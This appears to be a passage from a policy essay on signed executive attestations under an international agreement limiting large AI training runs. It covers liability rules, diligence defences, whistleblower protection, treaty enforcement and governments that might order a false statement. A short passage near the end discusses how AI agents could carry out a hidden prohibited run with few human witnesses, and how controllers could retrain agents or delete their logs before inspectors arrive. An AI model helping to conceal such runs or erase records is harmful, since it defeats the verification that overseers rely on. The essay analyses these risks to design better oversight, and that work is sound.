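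The test still leaves a gap because it applies to the statement, not to the inquiry behind it. In the running example, the compute ledger listed a hardware test, and a tribunal might find that a signer relying on the ledger could reasonably say no prohibited run took place. An AI agreement should exempt only statements that were reasonable after the required inquiry.

Opponents gained more from the other changes. The legislature dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. A company becomes a large developer at $500 million in annual revenue, and $1 million is 0.2 per cent of that. The exemption protects people who tried to tell the truth, but dropping the audits also helps people who didn't, because it makes false statements harder to discover.

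### Does liability change who serves?

The New York letters predicted that good candidates would stay away, but neither gave figures on resignations or refused job offers. The Association of Corporate Counsel cited an SEC administrative judge who, while dismissing a case against a compliance officer, warned of "a real risk" that such cases would discourage competent people. The judge was informed and had no obvious stake in the rule, but the warning is still a prediction.

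The groups that objected to Part 504 also stood to benefit from a lighter rule. Their prediction was never tested, because the regulator dropped the criminal clause before anyone had to sign.

Since 2002, American listed companies have needed a chief executive and a finance chief to sign Sarbanes-Oxley certificates, and they still find people to do it. The Association of Corporate Counsel points out that a criminal violation requires wilfulness, so an officer who makes an honest mistake has little to fear from prosecutors. This experience suggests that companies can still fill these posts when the crime requires proof of knowledge. We can infer much less from it about strict liability, and nothing about whether the people who sign are better or worse than those who declined.

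To find out whether a law requiring personal attestations drives honest people away, researchers would have to compare who held the signing jobs, how long they stayed and what they earned before and after the law, at companies it covered and at similar companies it did not. Even then, higher turnover could mean that good people were leaving or that boards were removing bad ones, and the figures would leave out everyone who never applied.

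The evidence that liability drives away good signers is thin, although the fear is plausible. A verifier could collect better evidence in an agreement's first years by recording who refused to sign, who left shortly before a signing date, and how long companies took to replace them.

### What a signature costs the signer

A simple calculation shows how much the liability rule matters. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the company is hiding a breach in a given quarter, a 50 per cent chance that the verifier later discovers it, and a penalty of 1,000 for the signer. Under strict liability, a signature costs an average of

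0.05 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 25

Now suppose that a proper inquiry removes 80 per cent of hidden breaches, because the signer finds and reports them. Suppose also that the signer is liable only if the inquiry was deficient, which a tribunal would find in 10 per cent of cases. The average cost becomes

0.05 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 0.5

The comparison makes the second rule look better than it is, because a careful signer would also inquire under strict liability. The table separates the effect of inquiring from the effect of the rule. Its last column assumes that the signer signs 20 quarterly attestations over five years, with the same independent risk each time.

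| Liability rule and signer's conduct | Average cost per signature | Chance of a penalty, per signature | Chance of at least one penalty in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, no inquiry | 25 | 2.5% | 40% |
| Strict liability, inquiry made | 5 | 0.5% | 10% |
| Liable only for a deficient inquiry | 0.5 | 0.05% | 1% |

The last column is probably closer to how a candidate would think about the job. Few people would accept a one-in-ten chance of being ruined for other people's deceit, no matter how carefully they worked, but many would accept one in a hundred, particularly if most of that risk depended on their own diligence.

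The 0.5 is somewhat optimistic because it holds only if deficient inquiries remove as many breaches as good ones. If they remove none, the average rises to 2.5, and all of it falls on the signers whose inquiries were deficient. That would strengthen the case for the rule, because those are the people whose behaviour the agreement is meant to change.

Penalties are also only part of an honest signer's costs. In the earlier model, an inquiry cost the signer 1 and finding a breach cost 100. An inquiry that uncovers 80 per cent of breaches finds one in 4 per cent of quarters, at an average cost of 4. Including 0.5 for penalties, the honest signer's total is 1 + 4 + 0.5 = 5.5, most of which comes from finding breaches.

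Making that discovery less painful therefore helps twice. If reporting a breach cost the signer 20 instead of 100, the honest signer's total would fall from 5.5 to 2.3. The penalty needed to make a signer inquire would fall as well. On the earlier model's assumptions, it drops from 30 to

(1 + 0.05 × 20) ÷ 0.2 = 10

An agreement with smaller penalties can then prompt as much inquiry while frightening fewer people. But nearly every way of reassuring honest signers also helps dishonest ones.

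### Exceptions and corrections

A signer who can list exceptions on the form can tell the truth about a quarter in which something went wrong. New York's Part 504 requires a company to document the weaknesses it has identified, but its form has no place for the signer to list them. The state's later cybersecurity rule provides for a written acknowledgement of non-compliance.

A lawyer could abuse exceptions by adding the same one, "some jobs may be misdescribed", to every attestation. That would cover a hidden run and give the verifier no information. Each exception should therefore identify the unit, the jobs and the amount of computing involved, and give a date by which the company will resolve it. It should protect the signer against a charge of making a false statement, but not the company against the penalty for a breach.

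Honest signers also need time to correct mistakes. Under SB 53, a developer that learns more after reporting a serious incident may file an amended report, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes. A correction period in an AI agreement would let a signer correct an attestation without a personal penalty.

Someone could exploit the window by signing first and asking later, or by waiting to see whether inspectors were coming. It should close for any matter the verifier has already raised, and it should never excuse a signer who failed to inquire before signing. It also should not protect a signer who took part in the breach. Otherwise a chief executive could order a prohibited run, keep the model and still be protected by reporting the run on the last permitted day.

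A signer has to report the run promptly, because copies of a model can spread quickly, but can take a few weeks to correct the paperwork. California's SB 53 generally allows 15 days from discovering a safety incident to report it, or 24 hours if the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury. SB 1047, as the state legislature passed it, allowed 72 hours from when the developer learned either of the incident or of facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one had occurred. The reasonable-belief trigger is better for this purpose, because a signer cannot delay the deadline by refusing to draw the obvious conclusion.

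### A defence for signers who looked

The diligence defence matters most in the calculation above. A signer who completed the inquiry and followed up the warning signs would not be personally liable, even if a prohibited run later came to light. Similarly, British financial regulators can penalise senior managers who did not take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area.

Such a defence can end up testing only whether the signer did what everyone else does. Under SB 1047, a court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care could consider whether its safety protocol was inferior, comparable or superior to those of similar developers. That comparison makes sense in an industry with many companies and established practices. But only a handful of companies train the largest AI models, and if all of them inquired half-heartedly, each could cite the others' conduct in its defence.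 The agreement's own list of steps should be the minimum, whatever the industry does.

The signer should also have to prove the defence from the evidence file. This is a real burden on honest people, who may have inquired carefully but kept poor notes. But the signer controls the file, while a foreign verifier would find it very hard to prove that a conversation never took place.

Graded penalties treat carelessness differently from lying. Lawsky's own explanation, which separates inexperience from wilful blindness, suggests putting the main division between those two. A signer who overlooked one unit's reply might only have to correct the attestation. One who skipped the inquiry would pay a fine, one who ignored a warning sign could also lose the right to hold office, and one who knowingly lied could go to prison.

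An evasive executive may aim for the grade with the smallest fine. Someone who suspects a prohibited run would much rather be fined for "forgetting" the inquiry than for ignoring what it found. The two-part fine proposed earlier guards against this because the larger part applies whenever there was a breach, whatever the signer suspected.

### Power, pay and insurance

The Association of Corporate Counsel was right that people should not answer for systems they cannot change. A chief executive has authority over the whole company, and so has less reason to complain than a compliance officer. But the technical co-signer and the 60 unit heads may depend on others for staff, access and money. The company should have to give them what they need, and they should list any refusal as an exception.

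Excusing signers whose inquiries were underfunded protects honest people, but others could abuse it. A co-signer who would rather not find anything could ask for an impossibly large budget, receive half of it and blame the shortfall. A chief executive could approve an inadequate budget and later plead that the inquiry was underfunded. Lack of money should therefore excuse only people who asked for a specific amount, in writing, before the quarter ended, and had no power to approve it themselves.

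Honest signers also need protection against losing their jobs. The final version of California's SB 1047 barred developers from retaliating against employees who disclosed suspected violations to the state, and it defined "employee" to include corporate officers. SB 53 is narrower and protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious safety incidents. A chief executive or finance chief might not be covered.

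A board that wants a more cooperative signer can usually explain away dismissing its chief executive, for example by waiting two months and citing poor sales. Absolute protection from dismissal would be worse, because an executive about to lose the job could list a dubious exception and become impossible to remove. A better arrangement would leave the board free to dismiss the signer but require it to tell the verifier at once, so that the verifier could interview the departing signer in private. The company would also owe a year's pay to anyone dismissed within a year of refusing to sign or listing an exception, unless it could prove an unrelated reason.

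Insurance can create the opposite problem by protecting signers too well. Comizio and colleagues sensibly advised banks affected by Part 504 to review their indemnities, which are promises to cover executives' losses, and to seek wider liability insurance if necessary. But if an AI company reimburses 90 per cent of a penalty of 30, the signer pays only 3 and again has no reason to inquire. The penalty would have to be 300 for the signer to pay the original 30.

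Banning all help with legal costs and penalties would frighten honest people, who could spend a fortune defending themselves even if they were innocent. The company should be free to pay the signer's legal costs, and the signer should have to repay them only after a finding of deliberate wrongdoing. Neither the company nor an insurer should pay the signer's penalty.

Companies would probably respond by raising salaries. This is much less harmful than reimbursing penalties, because signers receive their salary whether or not they inquire. Higher pay therefore makes the job more attractive without weakening the incentive to inquire. It could still attract reckless people who underestimate the risk. An unexplained bonus from the board after a penalty amounts to reimbursement, so the verifier should see the signer's pay for a few years after any penalty.

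A fine cannot deter a signer who is unable to pay it, so the company could hold back part of that signer's pay for several years in an account that an independent trustee controls. If the withheld amount at least equalled the fine for a missing inquiry, a signer without savings would have as much reason to ask questions as a rich one.

### A draft clause on protecting signers

The following wording is new:

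> A signer is not personally liable for an inaccurate attestation if they prove from the evidence file that they completed the required inquiry, followed up every warning sign and disclosed every known exception. Each exception must identify the unit, jobs and computing concerned and give a date for resolving it. Disclosing an exception does not excuse the company. The signer must report a suspected breach within 72 hours of learning facts that make it reasonable to believe there is one, and may correct the attestation within 30 days without personal penalty. This protection does not cover a missing inquiry, a matter the verifier had already raised or a breach in which the signer took part. Lying about the inquiry is a crime, even if no run exceeded the limit. The company must give signers, co-signers and sub-certifiers the authority and money to inquire, and may not narrow the definition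 of a warning sign. It must tell the verifier immediately if any of them refuses to sign or leaves. If it dismisses anyone within a year of their refusing to sign or disclosing an exception, it must pay them a year's salary unless it proves that the reason was unrelated. The company may pay a signer's legal costs, but neither it nor an insurer may pay a signer's penalty.

In the running example, a chief executive who inquired properly but was convincingly lied to would owe nothing, while the company and the two guilty unit heads would remain liable. A chief executive who instead found the run while checking the supposed hardware test would report it within 72 hours and list it as an exception. The board might be furious, but dismissing the chief executive would cost the company a year's salary and prompt a visit from the verifier.

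A chief executive who never asked would have no defence and would pay the fine personally. One who had ordered the run could not escape by confessing after inspectors wrote to ask about the 35-hour test. One who had ordered it and forged a complete evidence file might still pass for an honest signer and so receive every protection in the clause.

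## What a signature is worth when states enforce it, or want the lie

Every penalty for a false attestation depends on a government willing to impose it. A chief executive who lies to a foreign verifier commits a crime only if national law makes it one.

### From the treaty to the signer

Treaties usually require each state to pass the necessary laws. Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires members to prohibit people and companies on their territory from doing anything the Convention forbids to states. Members must make violations a crime, including those committed by their citizens abroad. They must also give one another legal assistance, set up a national authority to deal with the international organisation, and report the laws they have passed.

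An AI agreement could copy this structure but should add a deadline. Six years after the Convention came into force, only about a third of its members had laws covering all the main points. Scher and colleagues would let countries keep using their AI chips as long as inspectors can monitor them. The agreement could also require those countries to pass an attestation law before they can keep using the chips.

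It should also name the offence. Article VII concerns prohibited activities, and a company's false statement is not obviously one of them. The article on research in the draft by Scher and colleagues has a similar gap, because it requires states to penalise people who conduct restricted research but does not mention people who lie about it. National courts may not fill such gaps. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court refused to apply the American chemical weapons law to a woman who had tried to poison a romantic rival, although the law's wording seemed to cover her.

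### Who receives the attestation and the evidence

If the chief executive gives the attestation only to the national authority, officials can demand changes before anyone abroad sees it. The chief executive should therefore send it to the national authority and the Coalition Technical Body at the same time. Under the draft, the Technical Body passes everything it receives, unfiltered, to the American and Chinese governments.

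This is a good reason not to give the Technical Body a copy of the evidence file. An American company's file would reach Beijing, a Chinese company's would reach Washington, and a French company's would reach both. Inspectors who read a file on the company's premises should take away only what they need to prove a statement false. National prosecutors could demand the rest under their ordinary powers.

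Even getting access to evidence files may be difficult. China's Data Security Law prohibits companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law-enforcement agencies without official approval. For more than a decade, China also kept American regulators from inspecting the auditors of Chinese companies listed in New York, partly on grounds of state secrecy. In 2020 Congress threatened to remove those companies from American exchanges, and in 2022 China let the regulators examine audit papers in Hong Kong. An AI agreement could promise access from the start, but it would also need a penalty strong enough to deter refusal.

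### Trials and signers who leave

The signer's home country is the natural place for a criminal trial, because most witnesses and documents are there. The danger is that its courts will hold a token trial and acquit the signer. A foreign court might be stricter, but neither the United States nor China is likely to let the other imprison the head of one of its leading AI companies.

A workable compromise would leave prison sentences to the home courts and have an international tribunal decide only whether the attestation was false and whether the inquiry was adequate. The tribunal's findings could end the company's permission to run large clusters and bar the signer from signing again, even if the home court acquitted.

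A signer might also leave the country before anyone discovers the lie. The United States and China have no extradition treaty, and Chinese law forbids the extradition of Chinese citizens. Treaties on hijacking and torture require a state that finds a suspect on its territory either to extradite the person or to refer the case to its own prosecutors. An AI agreement could include the same requirement.

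But the person who fled might be a whistleblower. A chief executive who signed a false attestation under pressure and then escaped to report it has technically committed the offence, and the government that applied the pressure could demand extradition. Scher and colleagues would require states to offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families, and their ban on retaliation covers criminal charges. The agreement should add that no state may extradite anyone over an attestation until the Technical Body has interviewed that person in private. Signers who lied under threat should have a defence if they told the verifier as soon as they safely could.

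### Self-incrimination

When the attestation falls due, a chief executive who took part in a breach can confess, lie or refuse to sign. American constitutional law may protect the refusal. In *Marchetti v. United States* (1968), the Supreme Court held that the government could not punish a gambler for failing to register, because registering would have helped incriminate him. The Court confirmed in *Brogan v. United States* (1998) that the Constitution does not protect lying. Companies have no right against self-incrimination, so the company would still have to produce its evidence file. Chinese law forbids investigators from forcing people to incriminate themselves, but also requires suspects to answer relevant questions truthfully.

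The agreement should therefore place the duty on the company, which would lose permission to run its large clusters if no eligible person signed. A refusal would alert the verifier without forcing anyone to confess.

States could go further and promise not to use a signer's disclosures as evidence against them. The promise would have to bind every party to the agreement, because the American right against self-incrimination does not cover fear of prosecution abroad. Such a promise could also ruin a later trial. In 1990 an appeals court set aside Oliver North's convictions in the Iran-Contra affair because his testimony to Congress, given under such a promise, might have influenced witnesses. The risk is worth taking for a unit head who reveals a run, but not for the executive who ordered it.

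### State secrets

A signer can disclose that the attestation leaves out secret government work, but even a small exception could hide a prohibited run. At full speed, 129 of the company's 10,000 chips, or about 1.3 per cent, could complete such a run in one quarter.

Scher and colleagues propose that sensitive facilities have more automated monitoring than others and give foreign inspectors less physical access. The attestation should exclude secret work only if it runs on chips monitored this way. A cleared official could sign a separate statement about those chips, although the government would then be vouching for itself.

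Secrecy laws would also need an exemption. The draft cancels non-disclosure agreements that would silence whistleblowers, but a signer who lists a lawful secret project is not reporting a violation, so they might still be prosecuted. National law should allow signers to tell the Technical Body how many chips the project used and when.

### When the government wants the lie

The government itself may want the prohibited run. Officials might tell the chief executive that it is vital to national security and that the attestation must not mention it. The signer could then expect protection for lying and punishment for telling the truth. An American president could even pardon the signer before prosecutors brought charges.

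The penalty F in the earlier model of the decision to inquire falls to zero. Other countries could freeze the signer's foreign assets or refuse a visa, but these measures would have little effect on someone who keeps their money at home and doesn't travel.

Governments have made false declarations before. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq told United Nations inspectors that it had not run an offensive biological weapons programme. The inspectors learned from suppliers that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of material for growing bacteria, far more than its hospitals could have used. Iraq admitted the programme in July 1995. The false declarations were useful because inspectors could compare them with records outside Iraq's control.

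An attestation could still make a state's lie harder to maintain in four ways, although a determined government could counter each of them.

**More people must lie.** Without an attestation, the government mainly needs the people who carry out the run to stay silent. With one, it may also need the chief executive, the technical co-signer and several sub-certifiers to sign something they know is false. If 20 people carry out the run, the attestation brings in another five, and each has a 1 per cent chance of exposing it within a year, the chance that somebody does rises from 18 to 22 per cent.

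The government could fill those five posts with loyal people. It could also keep an honest chief executive in place and supply forged records. That executive would complete the whole inquiry, sign sincerely and be a far more convincing witness than a liar. The agreement's safeguards would then help the government deceive the verifier.

**Interviewers can ask about specific details.** They can separately question the chief executive, the co-signer and the engineer who investigated the supposed hardware test, asking each of them who saw the results, when and where. If they invented a meeting, their accounts of it may differ.

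Signers can also rehearse their answers, and their government may have someone in the room when they are interviewed. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, American and Chinese interviewers question researchers in restricted or neighbouring fields, and the researcher's home state may oversee the interview "to ensure no misconduct". The overseer could be there to make sure the researcher keeps to an agreed story. In another version of the text, *Article IX*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an international agency conducts the interviews, with no provision for an overseer. This version would suit attestations better if the agency could interview every signer, including those who are not researchers.

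**A signed statement gives employees a specific claim to contradict.** An engineer who worked on the run may not know what the company has told the verifier. If the engineer reads the chief executive's statement that no such run took place, they can report that it is false. The draft would allow anonymous reports and give whistleblowers travel documents and safe passage. Scher and colleagues also consider paying whistleblowers, but warn that states might see this as bribing citizens to betray their country.

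A government could classify the attestation so that employees never see it. The verifier should therefore publish the signed statements, leaving out confidential exceptions. It is harder to stop a government from threatening the engineer's relatives or preventing the engineer from leaving the country. The draft bans both, but a government that is already violating the training limit may not respect the ban.

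**Refusals and resignations become signals of a possible breach.** Suppose that signers leave in 2.5 per cent of ordinary quarters and in 10 per cent of quarters with a hidden breach. If the verifier initially thinks a breach is 5 per cent likely, a departure raises the probability to about 17 per cent. That justifies an interview but proves little. A government could also forbid the signer to resign, or arrange a promotion to disguise the reason for leaving.

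Refusals can also mislead. In 2002 the UN Security Council gave inspectors in Iraq the right to interview scientists in private, or abroad with their families. Many of the scientists they approached insisted on having an Iraqi official present or on recording the conversation, which looked like concealment. After the 2003 invasion, American investigators found no stockpiles of banned weapons. People in a dictatorship have good reasons to avoid private conversations with foreign inspectors even when there is nothing to hide.

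### An older proposal to question people

The idea of checking what people know first appeared in a January 1956 memorandum by Lewis Bohn for the RAND Corporation, according to *An Assessment of Lie Detection Capability* (Orlansky, 1964), the declassified version of a 1962 study for the U.S. Department of Defense. RAND's *Psychological inspection* (1960) summarises the approach as looking for violations "in people, not in places".

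As Orlansky describes the scheme, an agreement would identify scientists, officers and political leaders who would know of any violation because of their positions. Inspectors would regularly question some of them, probably chosen at random, using a polygraph. Signs of deception in several people would justify a physical search. Bohn (1963), in *Whose Nuclear Test*, applied non-physical inspection to a ban on nuclear tests.

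The approach had advantages, because people remember an event after its physical traces have gone and may know about plans that have not yet left any. Their memory would be useful after a 35-hour training run, since inspectors who arrived a week later would find the chips doing something else.

The polygraph was the weak point. Orlansky found no acceptable data on its accuracy, although Defense Department agencies had performed about 200,000 examinations in ten years. One psychologist had predicted in 1941 that highly competent operators would be right about 80 per cent of the time. At that accuracy for both liars and truthful people, inspectors who questioned 30 people would suspect six on average if all were truthful, and nine if five were hiding a violation. But they would suspect nine or more about 13 per cent of the time even if everyone was truthful, so quarterly questioning would produce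 a false alarm roughly every two years.

Other objections apply equally to a signed attestation. Orlansky doubted that leaders would show signs of deception when they misled foreigners for what they saw as their country's good. He also observed, more than sixty years ago, that leaders "need not lie" if others kept them ignorant of important developments. The phrase "to the best of my knowledge" leaves the same loophole. A duty of inquiry closes it for a chief executive who could have found out the truth, but not for one whose government has forged the answers.

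There was also no sign that the Soviet Union would find questions more acceptable than searches. Finkelstein pointed out in *Arms inspection* (1962) that Soviet military strength depended far more on secrecy than Western strength did, and that even the United States might object to inspections that exposed industrial secrets. The test-ban treaty that the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed in August 1963 provided for neither kind of inspection.

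An attestation can include Bohn's question without requiring a lie detector, because inspectors can compare the signer's dates, names and job records with other evidence.

### Fewer people who know

Questioning people works only if one of them knows the answer. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom a few hundred are probably critical to the most advanced work. They see these small numbers as an advantage because governments can keep track of a small group. But a small group can also keep secrets more easily, and automation could make it even smaller.

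The table keeps the earlier assumptions that each person who knows about a run has a one-in-four chance of admitting it in an interview and a 1 per cent chance of exposing it unprompted within a year.

| People who know | Chance that somebody admits it, if inspectors interview them all | Chance that somebody exposes it unprompted within a year |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 99.7% | 18% |
| 5 | 76% | 5% |
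| 2 | 44% | 2% |
| 1 | 25% | 1% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% |

These figures also assume that people decide independently. A small team that a government has chosen for its loyalty would probably do worse than the table suggests, because its members would tend to stay silent together.

If AI agents did most of the work on a hidden run, perhaps only the official who ordered it and one engineer would know about it.

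An agreement could put people back into the process by requiring three employees from different units to approve every job above 10²² FLOP. In the running example, there would be at most about 3,100 such jobs a quarter, or 34 a day, so the work would be manageable. A hidden run that went through this procedure would have at least three witnesses, with about a 58 per cent chance that at least one would admit it in an interview. But the government could choose all three employees, they might approve jobs without checking them, and a run outside the ledger would need no approval.

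Inspectors might also question the AI agents, but whoever controls an agent can retrain it, replace it or delete its records before inspectors arrive. Its answers and logs should carry little weight unless independent records support them. As companies employ fewer people, the verifier will therefore have to rely more on monitoring the chips.

### What an attestation adds to inspections

The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. It compares governments' declarations with data from its own inspections and with other information, such as news reports and scientific papers (Krawec, 2026, *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*). An attestation could have the same role as a nuclear declaration, by committing the company to an account of the quarter that inspectors could compare with power measurements, chip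 deliveries and what employees say.

It would also help the verifier decide where to look. Suppose there is a 4 per cent chance of a hidden breach by a company acting alone and a 1 per cent chance of one ordered by a government. If the inquiry exposes 60 per cent of the company breaches and none of the government-ordered ones, the total chance of a hidden breach behind a signed attestation falls from 5 to 2.7 per cent, but the government-ordered share of that risk rises from 20 to 38 per cent. The verifier should then move inspectors from routine checks on company paperwork to places where a government could hide chips.

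Under the draft agreement, a challenge inspection (a search of a suspected site at short notice) needs the consensus of an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China, so either could block a search of its own territory. The inspected state must also approve the inspectors. Reliable evidence that contradicts an attestation should trigger an inspection without a vote.

Orlansky suggested that questioning people could reduce the number of physical inspections without reducing confidence. That may be true of breaches that a company hides from its own government. Reducing inspections would be dangerous where the government might be responsible, because the verifier would give them up in exchange for a statement that the government could dictate.
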